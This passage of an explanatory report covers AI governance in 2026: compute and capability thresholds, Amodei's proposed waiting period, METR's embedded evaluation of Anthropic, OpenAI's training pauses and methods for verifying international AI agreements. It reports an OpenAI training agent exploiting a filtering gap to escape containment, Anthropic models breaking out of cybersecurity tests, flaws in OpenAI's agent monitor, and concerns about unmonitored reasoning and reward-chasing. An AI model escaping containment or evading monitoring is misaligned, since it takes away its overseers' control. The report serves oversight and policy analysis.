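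Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would help for a while. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and legislators will have to lower the threshold again.

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed measuring pretraining loss partly because it is available before the reinforcement learning that may make a model dangerous. It also doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do. But it doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds, in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

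A capability score is harder to fake than loss. A company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' losses are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into units differently. He still wants every company to publish its figures, because each company's trend is informative.

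Kaplan is concerned that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. He has some evidence from Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, in which misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks the monitoring models will also improve.

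A capability score such as Epoch's captures what reinforcement learning adds, but it can be measured only once the model exists. Also, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, nobody has a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A rule that applied to gains of five points might therefore cover a minor upgrade one year and miss a major one the next.

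The speed-up that AI gives to research is closest to what Amodei fears, but it's the hardest of the three to define. One possible measure is code per engineer, which rose eightfold at Anthropic. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, published by the company, the typical respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four, though the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). These figures can all be right because they measure different things, but a law would have to pick one measure.

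| Threshold set by | When the figure is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods reach the same capability with less |
| Capability score | After training | A point doesn't always mean the same improvement |
| Research speed-up | Later, and only with access to the company | Estimates differ by a factor of four |

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how closely people supervise it. Embedded evaluators would test the unreleased models. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they can conflict, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Someone then has to decide which one takes priority.

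It may be better for regulators to use a company's total spending on compute to decide whether the law covers it, a capability score to start the wait, and the research speed-up to decide when to lengthen the wait. An imprecise score does less harm when it starts a wait than when it sets a hard ceiling, because a mistake delays a model by a couple of months instead of blocking it.

### Regulatory capture and the October draft

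Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was shaping the rules to its own advantage. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

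The speed limit itself fits the charge poorly. It exempts companies well behind the frontier, so it wouldn't keep small competitors out. If it applied only to the best model anywhere, it would hurt Anthropic most, because Anthropic was the leader. The charge is more plausible if every frontier company has to wait, because that would tend to preserve the existing order. Compulsory evaluators also fit Karpf's complaint that Anthropic asks for rules it already follows.

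A draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress is better evidence for Sacks. Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to issue the blocking order, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have had to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

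Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and automated AI research, but that it would have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. He concludes that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He quotes Mowshowitz, who argues that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

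Six weeks later, Amodei asked for the government to be able to block internal training through an administrative process. This large change makes the November outline look much less self-serving than the October draft. But the outline is not yet a bill, and how hard it is to stop a model will depend on the bill's wording.

Mowshowitz agrees with more of the November essay than his tone suggests. He accepts that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions despite competition from China, but he objects to the strategy behind the essay. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top on safety, and that it draws other companies into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence its competitors.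 A compulsory speed limit answers part of this objection because it would slow the race to superintelligence without relying on any company's example, though the companies would still be heading for superintelligence.

### State law and liability

The October draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Supporters of a single national standard want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Critics reply that Congress acts slowly, and this mattered more under the draft because it never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

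In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, and would let federal law override state rules only on the specific things it covers. But if a speed limit worked this way, and California required a 120-day wait while federal law required 60 days, a company could halve its wait by moving its research to another state. That is a reason to make the federal wait long enough to be useful on its own, but not a good reason to forbid states to act.

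Amodei wants to keep existing liability law. A company that failed to take reasonable care would pay for the harm it caused, and obeying the new rules wouldn't protect it from lawsuits. Both he and Mowshowitz reject the view that liability is enough by itself, Mowshowitz because he thinks the incentives are misaligned. The remaining dispute is over whether a company should have to pay only when it is at fault. Under Amodei's standard, a company whose agents escaped despite reasonable precautions might owe nothing. Karpf wants fines to slow the companies down, which would require a stricter rule that makes them pay whenever their products do damage.

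### How far Congress had got

In early December 2026, the five principles were still an outline in an essay. The closest bill to them was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with bipartisan support. He took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

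The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These cover much of Amodei's first two principles, but the summary doesn't list a waiting period. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee session in September to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

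House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federal legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats, whose leaders had called for an AI bill, were due to take control of both chambers in January. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. They could add a speed limit then, but the bill would probably still need the signature of a president who had dismissed calls for regulation.

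## Outside evaluators and pauses inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By early December 2026, the frontier companies had not agreed on a common pace and Congress had not imposed one. But Anthropic and OpenAI had each tried part of the idea on their own. Anthropic let outsiders measure how fast it was improving its models, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training.

### Supervisors without a regulator

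Amodei modelled embedded evaluators on bank supervisors. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks, where they read internal records and question staff throughout the year. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. Examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, partly because news that a bank is weak could start a run on it.

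Anthropic's evaluators have almost the opposite powers. They can publish their conclusions, but they can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can withdraw their access.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic announced its first partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will observe models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

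METR's team came next, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

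Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require redactions, as EconoTimes stressed in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so it can remove the evidence for a conclusion that METR publishes.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. METR meets the financial part of that standard, since it received no money for its work at Anthropic, only free use of the models. Accenture is a more awkward choice, because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside the company it will evaluate.

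Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

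The last objection is the most serious. More money could make METR bigger, and stricter rules could deal with friendships, but an evaluator that can lose access at any time has a reason to be careful about what it criticises. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's first big test as an inside observer began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and ended on 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered both stages of training, the compute used in each area, headcount, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.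 METR neither requested nor received access to use the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not all. For the published part of its case, METR used scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the growth rate fitted to scores before October 2025 with the rate fitted to scores since.

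| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only errors in the models' scores. The second row shows how much more the estimate varies with METR's choices, such as the distribution it assumes for the difficulty of test questions. Most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

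Inside access improved METR's measurement by letting it include unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Without those models, he says, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. Inside access also let METR date each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it rather than when the public could. The legal waiting period that Amodei later proposed would need the same kind of date to mark when the wait starts.

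The result surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward within days. They all now expected that in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down, AI would become good enough that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. The forecaster who had expected this soonest had previously given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

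### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in its training compute. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

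AI was still mostly helping people. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs that it soon might.

In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers could be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

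Suppose that better methods supply 55% of progress and compute supplies 45%, as Ho and colleagues' estimates imply. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if methods contribute 155 points where they used to contribute 55, so methods have to improve 2.8 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and research output is proportional to the square root of each:

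output ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, producing 2.8 times the output takes 2.8², or about eight, times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The match between 10 and 12 is suggestive at best, since the formula is a guess and staff voted with emoji. But the calculation shows why a pacing agreement has to specify exactly which speed it limits, because the figure could be 2 or 12 at the same company in the same month.

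### The August report and the threshold of two

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the April 2026 version, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reproduces, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible.

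In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

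In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that describing it as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

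The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because the threshold was 2, and because Anthropic wrote only in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that threshold. The omission from the public version is probably the best argument so far for embedded evaluators, since nobody outside the company could have found it.

A similar problem had come up before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

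Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn depends partly on the wording. The April wording compares progress with what would have happened without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which falls short of two. According to Cotra, the July wording compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The relevant figure is then METR's estimate of about two, and Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

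In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. A company that can choose between observed and expected progress has considerable control over when it declares that it has met a threshold.

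METR's review was also slow, appearing about 12 weeks after the August report. Under a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the company might already have been free to use the model by the time the public learned of the problem. Evaluators with permanent desks should be faster, but a wait that short would require them to be much faster.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of what might slow its research down, and forecasts for a future model. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on missing information. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

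Anthropic says these details could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason to withhold them, especially when the aim is to slow the frontier down. But a company could use the same rule to hide evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

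Legislators haven't received the full assessment either. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't give the committee the full assessment. She called the loss of verifiability "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the material. That would be a sensible compromise if the legislators could keep it secret, because they could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

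METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This omission is more worrying than the redactions. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research depends on that figure. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute, so it presumably doesn't regard the subject as off limits. Still, a company that was breaking a cap would want the power to stop such a check midway.

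METR also disclosed a smaller problem. While working on the assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In September, Karpf had predicted this kind of temptation. METR handled the case openly, but so few people do this work that a few accepted offers could leave no one on the team.

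### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The second pause was broader and was caused by an incident on 20 September, when OpenAI was training an agent to search for information using a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent first tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

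OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. In a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. According to OpenAI, the first assumption failed and the second held.

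OpenAI would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system again to look for others. It blocked the route at two separate layers and ended the pause on 1 October. Instead of resuming the original run, it planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying. The training had already penalised escapes of this kind, so a penalty alone evidently wasn't enough.

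TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can quickly stop a model's output once someone orders a halt.

Almost everything known about the second pause comes from OpenAI. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running, so customers would have noticed nothing. The pause couldn't have been detected from the public capability index either. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, a complete stop from 20 September to 1 October would have held OpenAI's score back by about 0.4 points, well inside the margin of error.

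What outsiders knew about the monitoring was not reassuring. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, and that METR hasn't verified this. The alarm on 20 September is evidence that the monitoring could catch an escape, but it may have missed others.

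### From one company to several

OpenAI's second pause followed much of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, but not the parts that involve anyone outside OpenAI. No competitor had to stop in response, and no third party decided whether OpenAI was ready to restart.

Anthropic cut back some work after its own models broke out of cybersecurity tests. 北京商报 reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. So Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both held back some work in 2026 without an agreement. But each was responding to its own accidents, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's.

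These pauses show that a frontier company can stop its most important work at short notice and survive. Hassabis and others had doubted that a pause could work unless the whole world joined, but a pause of eleven days clearly does not require that. The pauses are much weaker evidence about what a company would do in the two-developer game, where it gives up a real advantage by pacing. OpenAI had selfish reasons to repair a leaking training system, and it lost very little time. It might behave differently if it had to stop for six months with nothing to repair while Anthropic kept training.

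METR's assessment suggests that a limit on the rate of improvement would be hard to enforce. Suppose the companies agreed that none would improve its models at more than 1.5 times the old rate. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was twice the old rate, which would be a breach, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times, which would comply. A company facing a large penalty would certainly argue for the lower figure. METR needed eleven weeks and the company's cooperation to produce even this uncertain estimate. It was also an average over the previous year, so it would be of little use against a sudden acceleration.

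A rule about events, such as a pause or Amodei's waiting period, avoids this problem because an evaluator can check it using only dates from the company's logs. OpenAI's pause would have been easy to check if METR had had six people working in its offices with the right to see the records.

Comparing rivals is harder, because each company scores its models differently and won't show its methods to the others. A single evaluator working at all of them could apply a common test and tell each company whether the others were complying, without revealing how they trained their models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it already has some of the necessary contacts. But all five are American-owned, so Anthropic still wouldn't know whether Chinese developers such as Moonshot were complying.

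## How compliance with an international agreement could be verified

An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI works from the company's own records. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each government would have to allow for the other falsifying such records, perhaps with help from chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies. Researchers who design checks for that situation mostly begin with chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised ones that only a few companies can make. Datasets and algorithms are harder to track because they fit on a portable drive, and electricity use is harder to link to AI because almost everything uses electricity.

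In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how a government could find another country's AI chips, check that known chips weren't doing a large training run, and confirm that test results came from the right model. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars to cheat, so they wanted checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

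### Finding the chips

The low-tech way to verify compliance is to count AI chips in person. Each government would declare its AI data centres, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against a register, and cameras would show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today, and nuclear treaties have involved similarly close monitoring. New chips are fairly easy to track because the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 factories. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of where those chips were.

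Alternatively, chips could report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that whatever replied is at most 1,500 km away. An operator who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. However, each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a computer near the server reply instead.

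Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and over a year more to make up most of the chips in use. Sealing existing chips in tamper-proof boxes, each containing a small secure processor, would be quicker. They think the boxes would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

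Inspectors could also look for data centres, which might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. But a government could spread its chips across many smaller buildings and, as distributed training methods improve, still use them all to train one model. A cheating government's best chance is therefore probably to hide some chips before the first count, when nobody else knows how many it should have.

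### Ruling out a large training run

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Switching the chips off would remove the need to check, but it would also cut off everyone who uses existing models.

One way to keep those models running while restricting training is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. During training, chips have to share gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 140 gigabytes per step at two bytes each. A chip that answers users' questions sends out text, which takes a few kilobytes a page. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. They would need to monitor the network equipment but not see any code.

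Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year. However, the limit might also block legitimate work with images and video, and better methods for training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips draw, since training and answering questions tend to produce different patterns of power use. A government could disguise training by running it 20% slower, and it could easily accept that slowdown. To make this harder, inspectors could read the approved job's code once, record its power use while it runs, and watch for later departures from that pattern.

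The most informative check is to repeat part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen segments in a data centre that both governments trust. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. In a training run with 1,000 segments, re-running 60 would take 6% of the original compute.

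Forged records could still pass inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Only the join would be false, so a random sample would probably miss it. Inspectors could run a test that takes little compute on every segment, and require that the model start from random values and train on its data in a random order. But in some reinforcement learning the model generates its own data as it trains, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. This gap is serious because frontier companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

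### Accounting for the compute

Compute accounting is a bit like a financial audit. Inspectors estimate how many operations a site has performed, subtract those that they can match to declared jobs, and ask whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. The basic formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

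Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40%. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site performs:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the declared jobs add up to 2.1 × 10^26 operations, inspectors must explain the other 10^26, about a third of the site's work. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

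There may be an innocent explanation. A third of the chips may have been idle, which power meters would show, or the declared jobs may have run slowly. If each chip performed 2.7 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those jobs would have kept every chip busy for the whole 90 days.

Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run as 10^25 operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Power readings reflect the repeated work, so if the inspectors had used them to estimate the site's total, the factor of 1.5 would explain the whole gap (2.1 × 1.5 is about 3.1).

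Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently the operator could have run its jobs. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the equipment. If inspectors assume 4 × 10^14 operations a second but the operator has secretly reached 5 × 10^14, the site can perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The operator could then hide almost 8 × 10^25 of them while its declared jobs appeared to fill every hour. If inspectors assume the higher speed but an honest operator achieves only the lower one, a fifth of the site's capacity will look suspicious.

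Baker and colleagues suggest comparing each job's power pattern with the expected one, and helping honest operators run their jobs more efficiently. Some error will remain. An error of 5% at this site would be 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, that would be almost enough a year later to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today. Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chips suit situations where a small amount of undeclared work does little harm, which probably means the early years of an agreement.

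### Testing the right model

Governments might prefer to test each other's models, since test results are a more direct measure of progress than compute. The developer would want to keep its model secret, and the testers would want to keep their questions secret. The testers would also need to know that the developer hadn't given them a weaker model.

A trusted execution environment could meet all these needs. It is a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and inspectors could compare the hash from the test with one from the chips that serve users. Scher and Thiergart think researchers have nearly solved this in principle for simple tests, but estimate it needs one to four more years of work. Existing chips may not withstand physical tampering by a government.

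Matching hashes would show only that the tested model was the one in use. The developer could have trained that model to do badly on tests, or could have a better one it never declared.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, start from the fact that a careful cheat looks for the weakest check. Inspectors have to establish that the declared jobs took place as described and followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no secret data centres. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, a government that wanted to cheat and knew this would build the secret data centre.

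Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem.

| Layer | What it could detect | How a government could defeat it | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Code, models or data that don't match the declaration | Exploit a flaw or plant a backdoor | Taps and sensors outside the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared job | Encrypt the data, or keep it inside a server where the taps can't read it | Chip logs and re-running samples of the job |
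| Power meters and other physical sensors | More work than the operator declared, or a different kind | Imitate a declared job, or stay within the margin of error | Taps and chip logs, which record the data itself |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Technical checks and foreign intelligence |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Choose people who can lie convincingly | Technical checks and whistleblowers |
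| National intelligence | Secret projects, even without the other government's cooperation | Counter-intelligence | Tracking chips from the factory, and whistleblowers |

Taps and sensors can monitor only the data centres where they are installed, so the technical way to find secret sites would be to track chips from the factory. Another option is to build chips or servers that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission to run. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, but governments might fear that a rival could use it to switch off their chips.

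Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together miss only one in eight. The actual layers aren't fully independent, because a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But defeating the technical layers also takes people, such as engineers who can alter a chip design, and any of them might talk.

#### Hardware backdoors

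A hardware backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows about it bypass a chip's security. A government could have one built into its chips so that they reported a permitted job while doing a forbidden one. To look for backdoors, inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer, examine the circuits under an electron microscope and compare them with the declared design. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample of the chips. They also have to check the declared design itself for backdoors, which requires the chip company to disclose valuable secrets.

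Chips also have many accidental flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security technology of Intel and its competitor AMD. A software update might not fix flaws in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Separate taps and sensors avoid much of this problem, because they can be simpler than an AI chip and engineers can add them to existing equipment. But the government under inspection has to worry that the devices might spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use one simple, public design and dismantle random samples of each other's devices. Inspectors would read the data on site, under supervision, instead of receiving it over the internet.

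#### Protecting whistleblowers

Building a frontier model used to take many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models. Any of them could have revealed a large violation, but a government may be watching its researchers' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore want all relevant employees to regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so the government couldn't tell who had reported something.

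In the office, an employee could use a supervised computer to read what their employer had declared about their work, then tell the inspectors whether it was true. The inspectors wouldn't see the code. Both governments would agree beforehand on what a whistleblower may reveal. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and financial rewards, but paying only for reports that inspectors can confirm. They admit that a government might still find enough loyal people to hide a violation. A government will need fewer such people as AI takes over more of the work.

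### Research that needs only eight chips

Even if all these checks on chips worked perfectly, AI would still improve through better methods, which account for more than half of its progress by Ho and colleagues' estimates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that researchers had also stopped looking for better methods. It assumes an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence but leaves open which research the agreement would forbid.

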